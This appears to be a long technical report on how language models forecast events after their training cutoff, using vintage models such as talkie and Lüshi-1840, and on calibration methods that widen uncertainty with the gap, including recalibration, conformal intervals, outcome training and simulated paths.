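Most of the models discussed so far have recent cutoffs, so researchers can test them against only a few years of later events. With a model trained only on text from before 1931, they can use almost a century of events. The AI researcher Owain Evans called such models "vintage" in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, and proposed using them to test forecasting methods against history.

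In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" were under the model. The average improbability rose for events after the cutoff, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

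The curve looks like the growth of uncertainty for a quantity that returns to its average. But it measures how badly the model predicted the text, and text can be hard to predict for several reasons besides the passage of time.

### Measuring surprise in bits per byte

If a model gives a token probability *p*, its surprise at that token is −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and six bits for 1/64. For example, a model might give the three words in "Truman wins election" probabilities of 1/4,096, 1/64 and 1/64, for a total surprise of 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 bits. The phrase has 20 letters and spaces, at one byte each, so the score is 1.2 bits per byte. A model trained on text about the election might have a total surprise of only 8 bits, or 0.4 per byte. Dividing by length makes scores comparable across descriptions of different lengths and across models that split text into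 tokens differently.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used this measure on several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Their 2,344 events come from Wikipedia's timelines and run from 1700 to 2025. The table gives the average bits per byte for events before and after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Ratio |
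|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Talkie's rise of 0.47 bits per byte adds up to about 23 bits over a 50-byte description, which makes a typical later event about ten million times less probable under the model than a typical earlier one.

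The vintage models' scores, plotted by decade, start to rise around each model's own cutoff, while Llama's stay roughly flat. The rise comes at a different date for each model, which, like the jump in accuracy at the cutoff, is good evidence that missing data is part of the cause.

The before-and-after averages are weak evidence about growth with distance, though. Llama's ratio is as high as talkie's, but its later events fall within about two years of its cutoff, while talkie's are spread over 95 years. Llama has only 38 later events, and it was very probably trained on the Wikipedia timelines, which would make its score on events before its cutoff unusually low. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can have a large ratio without being tested on events decades after its cutoff.

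The wording of the test also adds to the rise. Luo and colleagues follow each description with "This took place in" and the year, and they include that phrase in the score. The number 1957 seldom appears in text from before 1914, so a model trained on such text will give that year a low probability whatever the event. If the year adds five extra bits to the total for a 50-byte text, the score rises by 0.1 bits per byte, more than a quarter of TypewriterLM's rise.

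### Why the curve might level off

The plateau may mean that talkie had reached the limit of what anyone could predict from 1930. Knowledge of particular people and disputes helps for a while, but most people who were prominent in 1930 had left public life by the 1960s. General knowledge, such as that governments fall and wars end in treaties, loses value much more slowly. On this explanation, the plateau is the level of surprise that remains when a model has only general knowledge to predict from.

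New vocabulary could produce much of the same curve. "Sputnik orbits Earth" is also 20 bytes long. Someone in 1930 might have expected artificial satellites but could not have known that name, and if encoding "Sputnik" takes 30 bits, the name alone adds 1.5 bits per byte. The 1950s and 1960s brought many such words. Old words also acquire new uses. Duderstadt and Helm, whose work inspired the talkie test, trace in *A Model of the Language Process* (2026) how "cell" went from biology and prisons to telephones in American English after 1990.

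Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured the effect of new words directly, using models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. He put period words and later words into matching sentences. His largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, a gap that modern Polish models did not show. If the gap were the same for talkie, new vocabulary would explain its whole rise of 0.47 by making up 15% of the bytes in later descriptions. Kocur's largest model has only 349 million parameters, so talkie's gap may well be different, but the effect of vocabulary is clearly large enough to matter.

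Language also changes for reasons unrelated to unforeseen events. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from five successive periods between 1750 and 1940, then tested each on text from all five (*Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*). They measured perplexity, which rises with the average surprise per token. Each model did best on its own period and steadily worse on text further from it in either direction. A model trained on text from 1910–1940 does not have to forecast the 1850s, so its higher perplexity on text from that decade must come from unfamiliar language and subjects. The same unfamiliarity presumably explains part of the rise on text written after a model's training period.

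Style can even determine which answer a model picks. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the past, some modern models do worse than chance when the answers are long, because they can assign a higher probability to a modern-sounding wrong answer than to the authentic one. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 everyday multiple-choice questions in 1800s prose, so that baking cookies, for instance, became baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie's accuracy barely changed, so style may be a smaller problem for it than for the others.

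However, style probably doesn't explain the bend in the curve. Wikipedia's editors wrote about the 1740s and the 1990s in the same present-day English, which should make descriptions of events from every period harder for a vintage model. New vocabulary could contribute to the bend because it appears along with the events.

The third possibility is that later knowledge leaked into the training data. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and a smaller early version had learned about Roosevelt's New Deal. Luo and colleagues linked two leaks in their own model to long-running serials that library catalogues date by their first year. The model learned about the 1918 founding of Czechoslovakia from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series begun in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act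 of 1964, possibly because it was trained on the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

To see how much information from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data, Luo and colleagues asked the models to explain events and give their dates. The chat version of talkie added something correct about 53% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it (about nine of 1,025). If it recalled leaked events as readily as earlier ones, its training data would have covered about 2% of the later events. The true share may be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in very few documents and so is harder to recall.

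Leaks like these would change the timing of talkie's rise more than its final height. The leaks that Levine and colleagues report concern the 1930s and 1940s, so they would make the first two decades after the cutoff look too predictable and make the model seem to get suddenly worse in the 1950s. Leakage would flatten the curve after the 1960s only if it were greater for later decades, which seems unlikely.

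Comparing where the curve bends for models with different cutoffs would help to choose between the first two explanations. If specific knowledge runs out after about thirty years, the curve for a model with a 1900 cutoff should level off around 1930. If the vocabulary of the 1950s and 1960s is the cause, both models' curves should climb in those decades.

### A rise without the cutoff

A Chinese model provides a stricter test of whether such a curve reveals a cutoff. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. He tested it on the Qing dynasty annals in an official history compiled between 1914 and 1927, which cover 1645 to 1911 year by year. Literary Chinese changed slowly and one compiler drafted the chapters for 1736 to 1874, so the language varies much less than in English texts from different periods.

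Some years are harder to predict than others, so Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprise by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. Lüshi-1840's surprise was 4% below Qwen's for events up to 1820 and 33% above it for events after 1840. Its surprise relative to Qwen's was therefore 1.38 times as high in the later period, with a 95% range of 1.33 to 1.44. For other modern models, this figure is about 1.00.

Models of older text without the 1840 cutoff also show a rise, with ratios from 1.09 to 1.20, so the cutoff may not explain all of the rise seen with it. One of these models, a small GPT-2 with a ratio of 1.09, had the test history itself in its training data but still predicted the text about the later events relatively less well. At least some of the rise can therefore occur without any missing knowledge.

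Liu then trained smaller models that differed mainly in their data. The model trained on books up to 1840 had a ratio of 1.33. Adding court records and other books from the following decades reduced the ratio to 1.16, though it increased the amount of text by only 2.7%. The two models were within 2% of each other for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin. So the missing records caused about half of the excess. Liu doesn't explain the rest, but possible reasons are that the extended model still has thinner coverage of the later period and that Qwen may know the end of the dynasty unusually well.

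The separation in the 1820s shows that the test depends more on the model's training sources than on its cutoff date. The court chronicles in Lüshi-1840's data stop in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. The model's relative surprise starts rising well before 1840 and continues to rise until the annals end in 1911. Liu also measured the share of six-character sequences from the annals that occur in the training data. It is 17% up to 1820, 9% for the 1840s and 2% to 4% after that. Much of the rise in surprise may therefore reflect a drop in the number of familiar phrases in the test text.

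A model trained only on books from before the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, scored 17% higher on surprise at events after 1840 than the model with data to 1840, though neither had records of those years. Liu attributes the difference to the later model's familiarity with Qing official prose. Some of it could also come from that model's more recent information, which is the effect a forecaster would care about, but the test can't separate the two.

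Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) used a similar design over a shorter period in *Mind the Gap*. They tested eleven models on the same text from 2018 and 2019. Each model was trained on the same amount of data, but the training periods moved back from near the test period in six-month steps, as far as September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the gap between the training data and the test text grew. Because the test text and the amount of training data were constant, harder questions or better models cannot explain this. The study is the best evidence here that prediction gets steadily worse as data ages, but it covers only about six years and does not separate changes in language from changes in the world.

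### Surprise and expected surprise

Even a curve free of all these problems would measure error without showing whether the forecasts were calibrated. Suppose two models predict which of eight candidates will win an election, and both give the actual winner a probability of 1/8. The first gives every candidate the same probability, while the second gives the remaining 7/8 to one losing candidate. Both forecasts score 3 bits of surprise, but only the first implied that a surprise of this size was likely.

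The entropy of a forecast is also its expected surprise if its probabilities are right, which is 3 bits for the first model and 0.54 bits for the second. If the second model averages 3 bits of surprise over many such forecasts, it is badly overconfident. A model can stay calibrated as its surprise rises, just as it can when its accuracy falls, if its uncertainty, measured here by entropy, rises to match.

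Braverman and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced this comparison for generated text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if

average surprise at its own text = average surprise at human text,

where both texts continue the same prompts. They tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and computer code, without looking at dates.

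No published study appears to have made the comparison for a vintage model at different distances from its cutoff. A researcher could give talkie the openings of news reports from years such as 1925, 1935 and 1955, sample many continuations of each, and compare the probabilities talkie assigns to these with the probability it assigns to the real report. Levine and colleagues plan further tests of how forecasting gets worse at longer horizons. *Chronologic* scores the probabilities talkie assigns to alternative answers, but its questions are about the past that talkie's training data describes. Talkie's base version has the best Brier scores among the models scored this way.

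Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy is too high and grows as they write, because each odd word makes the next ones harder to predict. A raw comparison of entropy with surprise could therefore make talkie look underconfident even about 1925. The researcher should keep the continuations short and look at how the gap between surprise and entropy changes across the cutoff. For example, if surprise rose from 1.1 to 1.6 bits per byte and entropy only from 1.3 to 1.4, entropy would go from 0.2 bits per byte above surprise to 0.2 below it. Base models are still the better choice, because Cao and colleagues also found that tuning a model to follow instructions lowers its entropy while making its predictions of human text worse.

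Vocabulary is the other difficulty. Talkie will continue a report dated 1957 in the English of 1930, so its entropy will barely reflect the chance of new words like "Sputnik". Its surprise would then exceed its entropy even if its expectations about the world were reasonable. Questions with a fixed list of answers avoid this problem, as in the test of T5's entropy on dated queries. For example, a researcher could ask which of the ten largest American cities of 1930 would have the most people in 1940, 1960 or 1980. All ten names are in Talkie's vocabulary, and the census gives the answers. Over enough questions of this kind, a model that made the frozen-world assumption would show higher surprise for later dates but no increase in entropy.

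## What makes a model's uncertainty widen by the right amount?

A developer can shorten the total gap by letting the model search for news, but search cannot remove it entirely, so the developer also has to make the model's probabilities reflect what remains. Methods range from adding a few sentences to the prompt to retraining the model.

### Asking about the whole gap

A better prompt is the easiest fix for a model that doesn't account for the time since its cutoff. The user gives the model today's date and asks for the latest relevant fact from its training data, the date of that fact, and what may have changed since. The user then asks how often facts of this kind change over the whole period up to the resolution date. For the minister, a gap of fourteen months and an average tenure of four years give a 75% chance that she is still in office.

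The model only has to supply a rough estimate of the average tenure, since a program can do the rest of the calculation. An average of three years would give 68% and an average of five years 79%, while counting only the two months in the question would give 96%.

There is little direct evidence on how well such prompts work. A model can give the correct date without adjusting the rest of its output, as the tests of verb tense showed. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the prompt included a warning that the question date may fall after the model's cutoff, and an instruction to rely on durable background knowledge and "widen uncertainty" if the prompt contained too little news. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.110 with this prompt. The study used the same instructions throughout, so we can't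 tell whether the warning helped. A general reminder to be uncertain can also make a model hedge on everything, as GPT-5.1 did with citations.

Breaking the forecast into parts may work better than a reminder. *LEAP* (2026) combines a starting probability for each answer with separate judgments about the evidence. On all four of the study's measures, this method's lead over a single direct forecast grew as the time between the evidence and the outcome increased. Without the starting probability, the method lost its lead on one benchmark, which is some support for asking about base rates. However, better scores at long gaps do not show that the model's confidence was right at each distance.

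### What search adds and what it leaves

An article from last week that names the minister should raise the model's forecast from 75% to about 96%, because only the two-month forecast horizon is still uncertain.

Often the search finds nothing about the minister, which is still informative because a resignation would probably have made the news. Before searching, the model should give a 22% chance that she left during the missing year. If the search tool would find 90% of resignations, finding none lowers that chance to about 3%. If it would find only half, the chance falls to about 12%. The model therefore needs some idea of how many resignations its search tool would find, and should be more cautious about local officials in small countries than about American cabinet members.

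News can also make forecasts worse. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 forecasting-site questions created between January and July 2025. The models answered each question once with only the question and its creation date, and once with up to ten news excerpts from before that date. The table gives the four models' average accuracy.

| Subject | Without news | With news |
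|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all subjects, accuracy fell from 64% to 62%. Each subject has only 25 questions, so some of the changes in individual subjects may be due to chance. The study's calibration figures are less reliable, because the models seem to have sometimes given the probability of "yes" and sometimes their confidence in the answer they chose.

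Karkar and Chopra identify three kinds of error in the models' reasoning. The first is recency bias. When asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model without news correctly answered "no", reasoning that the index tended to fall back from such levels, but it answered "yes" when given articles about record highs. The second is giving too much weight to rumour. A model switched from "no" to "yes" on whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June after reading headlines from late April and May that called such a rise likely. The third is a shift in definitions. A model correctly took "MATS applications" to refer to an academic programme, until search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show led it to answer a different question.

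The first two errors are the opposite of the frozen-world assumption. Journalists write about things that may be about to change and seldom report that a minister is still in office. A model that treats the news as a fair sample of the world will expect too much change, especially over short horizons.

The effect probably depends on the model and the type of question. Only one of the four models, GPT-5, improved in overall accuracy, from 63% to 66%. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that retrieved news raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across a range of models. Their questions ask for a name or a place, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, and an article can supply the candidates. But better accuracy does not guarantee better calibration, and web search did not reliably improve calibration in the study of scientific forecasting.

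A market price summarizes recent news, and it may be better to combine it with the model's forecast afterwards than to put it in the prompt. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 questions, comparing the models with outside forecasts from markets, human forecasters or statistical models. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than the outside forecasts' after calibration, but adding the models' forecasts still improved the outside score by 3.4%. Showing the models the outside forecast beforehand cut what they could add by about half.

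### Correcting probabilities by the length of the gap

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without changing the model, using its record on questions that have already resolved. It can correct for the time since cutoff, the forecast horizon or both, depending on how the developer groups those questions.

The correction works on log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 for a probability of 50% and 2.94 for 95%. If *b* is the base rate and *s* is a slope, the corrected forecast has

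log-odds = log-odds(*b*) + *s* × (log-odds(*p*) − log-odds(*b*)).

A slope of 1 leaves the forecast as it is, and a slope of 0 replaces it with the base rate. Suppose a model's forecast is 0.95 and the base rate is 0.60. Their log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41, so the forecast is 2.54 above the base rate. A slope of 0.5 halves this distance to 1.27, which gives log-odds of 1.68 and a probability of about 0.84. A slope of 0.25 gives about 0.74.

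To make the correction depend on the gap, the developer sorts resolved forecasts into ranges of total gap, such as under three months, three to nine months and nine to eighteen months. Within each range, the developer uses Platt scaling, a logistic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts' log-odds, to estimate the slope and an intercept that reflects the base rate. If a model's forecasts reflect the frozen-world assumption, the slope should fall as the gap grows, because the forecasts stay just as extreme while the information behind them gets older. The base rate also has to match the gap.

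This takes many resolved questions. If the forecasts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, a slope estimated from 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.15, which is too large to reliably tell a slope of 0.5 in one range from 0.25 in the next. With 400 questions in each range, the standard error falls to about 0.07. If the data include the same question at several horizons, the developer should keep every version of a test question out of the fit. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that its calibration results may be optimistic because other versions could remain in the fit.

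Data for long gaps are also slow to arrive. If a model's data ends in January 2026, no question at a gap of fourteen months can resolve until the end of March 2027. A new model therefore has only short-gap questions to learn from, and many users will have moved to its successor by the time questions at longer gaps resolve. The developer could use slopes measured for an older model from that model's own cutoff, but this assumes that both models make the same errors.

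When a group has little data, statisticians often mix its own estimate with the overall one. Tiwari and colleagues do this for different sources of questions, giving a group's own fit a weight of *n*/(*n* + 50), where *n* is its number of resolved questions. This method could work badly when questions are grouped by gap length. Suppose the overall slope is 0.8, mostly from short gaps, and the right slope for long gaps is 0.25. With 20 long-gap questions, the group's own fit gets a weight of 0.29, so even if that fit is exactly right, the mixed slope is 0.64. Fitting a smooth curve through the slopes might work better, as *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) does for sports markets, using five ranges of time to expiry.

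The right slope can vary widely on prediction markets. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted slopes to trades on the American market Kalshi, grouped by subject, trade size and time to resolution. The average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. A slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%, so the distant forecasts were underconfident. For weather contracts, the slope rose from 0.69 to 1.37 over the same range. Ignoring the intercept, a weather contract priced at 70% should be corrected to 64% in the last hour but to 76% more than a month ahead. A correction fitted only to the final hour would lower the distant price when it should be raised.

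Developers should not copy these slopes for language models. Traders must tie up money until a contract settles, and *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues that the same price can therefore mean different things at different horizons. Traders also follow the news, so they have no equivalent of a model's time since cutoff. No published study appears to have fitted slopes to a language model's forecasts by total gap.

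Corrections for language models have often failed to carry over even from one set of questions to another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) improved a search-based system by applying a slope of 1.73, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same slope to GPT-5.1's forecasts, it made them worse. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), Platt scaling fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions reduced Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.111 to 0.079 on later questions from those sites, but raised it from 0.097 to 0.148 on questions from Kalshi.

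*AIA Forecaster* adds that recalibration helps only if the forecast is already on the correct side of 50%. This is true of a correction centred on 50%, which can never move a forecast past 50%. The limitation is serious for old data. After 36 months, the chance that the last known minister is still in office is 47%, but such a correction would lower a model's 95% forecast no further than 50%. A correction centred on the 36-month base rate could lower it to 47%.

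A more flexible approach is to train a small second model to make the correction. Dai and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model the question and the first model's forecast, and trained it on both real outcomes and human forecasts. The small model reduced Qwen3-32B's ECE on Kalshi to 0.059. Unlike a single slope, it can correct a forecast about a minister differently from one about a share price. Its input does not include the gap between the training cutoff and the question date, but a developer could easily add both dates.

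### Intervals fitted separately by horizon

For numerical forecasts, conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to build an interval with a known chance of containing the outcome. Suppose a model has made 99 inflation forecasts, each with a total gap of about fourteen months. The developer sorts the absolute errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 1.8 percentage points. The next interval is the model's central forecast plus or minus 1.8 points. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, this interval has a 90% chance of containing the actual inflation rate.

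The developer repeats this for other gaps, and the 90th smallest error at two months might be only 0.6 points. The intervals then widen as fast as the model's errors grow, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether inflation drifts or returns to an average. A 90% interval needs at least nine past errors at each gap, and with only nine it uses the largest.

A single correction for all horizons would not be enough. Anna, the invented forecaster whose intervals never widen, averaged 69% coverage over five months. Making all her intervals 1.75 times as wide would raise the average to 90%, but they would then contain the truth 99.6% of the time at one month and only 80% at five months.

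The coverage guarantee depends on the new question being like the old ones. If a shock makes errors 1.5 times as large as in the past data, and the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval will contain the true value only about 73% of the time. The guarantee is also an average, so coverage could be 98% for stable countries and 60% for unstable ones. 99 monthly forecasts that each look fourteen months ahead overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than forecasts for 99 separate periods.

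One way to adjust for changing conditions is to widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them slightly after each success. This works well for forecasts one day ahead. But for forecasts a year ahead, the developer learns about a miss a year after making the forecast, when the shock that caused it may be over.

### Training on resolved questions

A developer can also train the model itself to give better probabilities. For a question that has already resolved, the model writes several answers, each ending in a probability. A scoring rule scores each probability against the outcome, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. The rule should be "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really believes. The Brier score and the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) are both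 proper.

A proper scoring rule rewards the right probability only for the questions in the training set. If every question about a minister has a total gap of two months, the best answer is always about 96%, and training doesn't teach the model to answer differently at fourteen months. If half the questions instead have a gap of fourteen months, a model that ignores the gap does best by answering about 85% to all of them. A model that answers 96% at two months and 75% at fourteen improves its average Brier score by about 0.011. This improvement is small compared with the effect of luck on any single outcome, so the training set has to contain many such questions. The model also needs the question date and its own cutoff to tell the two kinds of question apart.

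Results so far are good for overall calibration. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with the log score as the reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions with five different scoring rules. Chandak and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions written from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. The table gives the ECE before and after training, including Dai and colleagues' separate tests of both Qwen models.

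| Model | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Metaculus | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B | written from news | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-32B (tested by Dai and colleagues) | Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.111 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B (tested by Dai and colleagues) | Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-8B (tested by Dai and colleagues) | Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.164 | 0.084 |
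| Qwen3-8B (tested by Dai and colleagues) | Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, log score | written from news | 0.110 | 0.043 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, worst of the five rules | written from news | 0.110 | 0.095 |

Some of the improvement may come from learning the base rate of one set of questions. Only 27% of GPT-OSS-120B's training questions and 28.5% of its test questions resolved "yes", and after training the model gave low probabilities much more often. Its ability to separate "yes" from "no" questions improved only slightly, with AUROC rising from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751. Learning a base rate could also explain why Qwen3-32B got worse on Kalshi, if "yes" was more common there than in its training data.

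The choice of reward also matters. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers produced a badly overconfident model. Rewarding only a version of the Brier score led the model to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Adding the two rewards together reduced this to 4% and gave the best results.

None of these results shows that the models learned to widen their uncertainty with the gap. Both studies by Turtel and colleagues put recent news in the prompt and used horizons of at most about three months, so the total gap was usually short. Neither reports scores by horizon. Chandak and colleagues come closer to varying the gap by giving the model zero to five news excerpts during training. With no excerpts, the model had to rely on its own older knowledge.

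The trained model's accuracy and Brier score still got gradually worse from May to August 2025. The newest articles available for each question were always from a month before it resolved, so a longer gap since the latest news cannot explain the decline. The model's older background knowledge could explain it, but so could harder questions, and the August scores are based on only 47 questions. These scores also do not separate accuracy from confidence, so the model may have become suitably less confident as it became less accurate.

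Training also affected the consistency of forecasts for distant dates, in checks on events up to 2028. One measure of inconsistency fell by 67% for related forecasts that should follow a set order, but rose by 46% for the probabilities of an event and its opposite.

Training for long gaps faces the same data shortage as recalibration. A model may remember events from before its cutoff, so Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest training on the ones it remembers poorly, in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. This would provide more questions but not longer gaps, because the model still has up-to-date general knowledge of that period. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the memory problem by training models on live questions, but a question with a one-year horizon gives no reward for a year. To train on two-year gaps today, a developer would have to start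 from a model whose training data ended at least two years ago.

### Simulating the future step by step

With all of these methods, the model gives a single probability or interval for the resolution date. A forecaster can instead have the model simulate events month by month. The model describes what might happen in the first month after its data ends, then what might follow in the next month, and so on until the resolution date. If it generates 200 such paths, the forecast is the share in which the minister is still in office. The simulation starts at the latest information, so it covers both the time since cutoff and the horizon.

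Uncertainty then accumulates by itself. If the minister has a 97.9% chance of staying in office each month, she is still there after fourteen months in about 75% of paths. Events within a path are also connected, so if a coalition collapses, the minister, the budget and the election date can all change together, as they would in a real shock.

Models that forecast number series already work this way. *Methodological Insights into Structural Causal Modelling and Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting for Economic Indicators* (Cerutti, 2025) describes one such model, Chronos. Chronos divides the range of possible values into bins and treats each bin as a token, so that a language-model architecture can predict the next value as if it were the next word. It draws a value from its predicted distribution, adds it to the series and predicts again. After many runs, the middle 90% of the values at each date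 form the prediction interval. If Chronos has learned how a series moves, its intervals will keep widening for a random walk and level off for a series that returns to its average. Cerutti gave Chronos ten years of quarterly American unemployment figures and reports accurate forecasts one and two quarters ahead, but that horizon is too short to show whether the intervals widen at the right rate.

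A language model writing about politics has a harder task, because small errors in each step compound. If the model gives a minister a 99.5% chance of staying in office each month, the chance of lasting fourteen months is 93%. If it gives a 95% monthly chance, the fourteen-month figure falls to 49%. The model could easily make the mistake of choosing the lower monthly figure, since stories in which nothing happens are rare in its training data. A developer could check the monthly rates against real records before trusting the longer forecasts.

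Asking the same question many times cannot replace simulating a path, because every answer starts from the same outdated information. Averaging removes random variation between answers but not the error they share. In *Future-as-Label*, taking the median of seven forecasts from Qwen3-32B did not improve its ECE on Metaculus questions, which went from 0.218 to 0.229. *CHAIN* (2026) reports that averaging five forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 reduced ECE only from 0.152 to 0.149. Its own method, which reasons over a network of linked events, did better on all four measures with the same number of model calls. This method is related to simulating paths, but the comparison does not test whether uncertainty grows correctly with time.

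### Choosing and combining the methods

The methods differ greatly in cost, and each still lacks an important test.

| Method | Part of the gap it addresses | Main cost | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about the total gap | time since cutoff and horizon | a few sentences | the same questions with and without the prompt, at several gaps |
| Search | time since cutoff | several searches per question | calibration by the age of the newest article |
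| Recalibration by gap | whichever gaps are in the data | hundreds of resolved questions per range | slopes carried over from an older model |
| Conformal intervals | whichever gaps are in the data | dozens of past errors per gap | coverage during a shock |
| Outcome training | gaps in the training set | about 1,000 hours of high-end chip time for Qwen3-8B | calibration at gaps of a year or more |
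| Simulated paths | time since cutoff and horizon | hundreds of long answers per question | whether monthly rates match real ones |

Outcome training takes more compute than the table suggests, because Chandak and colleagues used about 20,000 chip-hours across all their experiments. It is unclear whether this is a better use of compute than correcting the forecasts afterwards. Dai and colleagues' small calibrator had a lower ECE on Kalshi than either trained Qwen model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for a direct comparison of the two approaches with the same model, data and amount of compute.

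A developer who needs something now can sensibly start with prompting and search, which need no record of past forecasts. Recalibration should come last, because any change to the prompt, the search tool or the model changes the errors that recalibration has to correct. For example, a developer might fit a slope of 0.5 to a model that answered 95% when it should have answered 84%. If a better prompt then leads the model to answer 84% by itself, the old correction will lower that good forecast to 74%.
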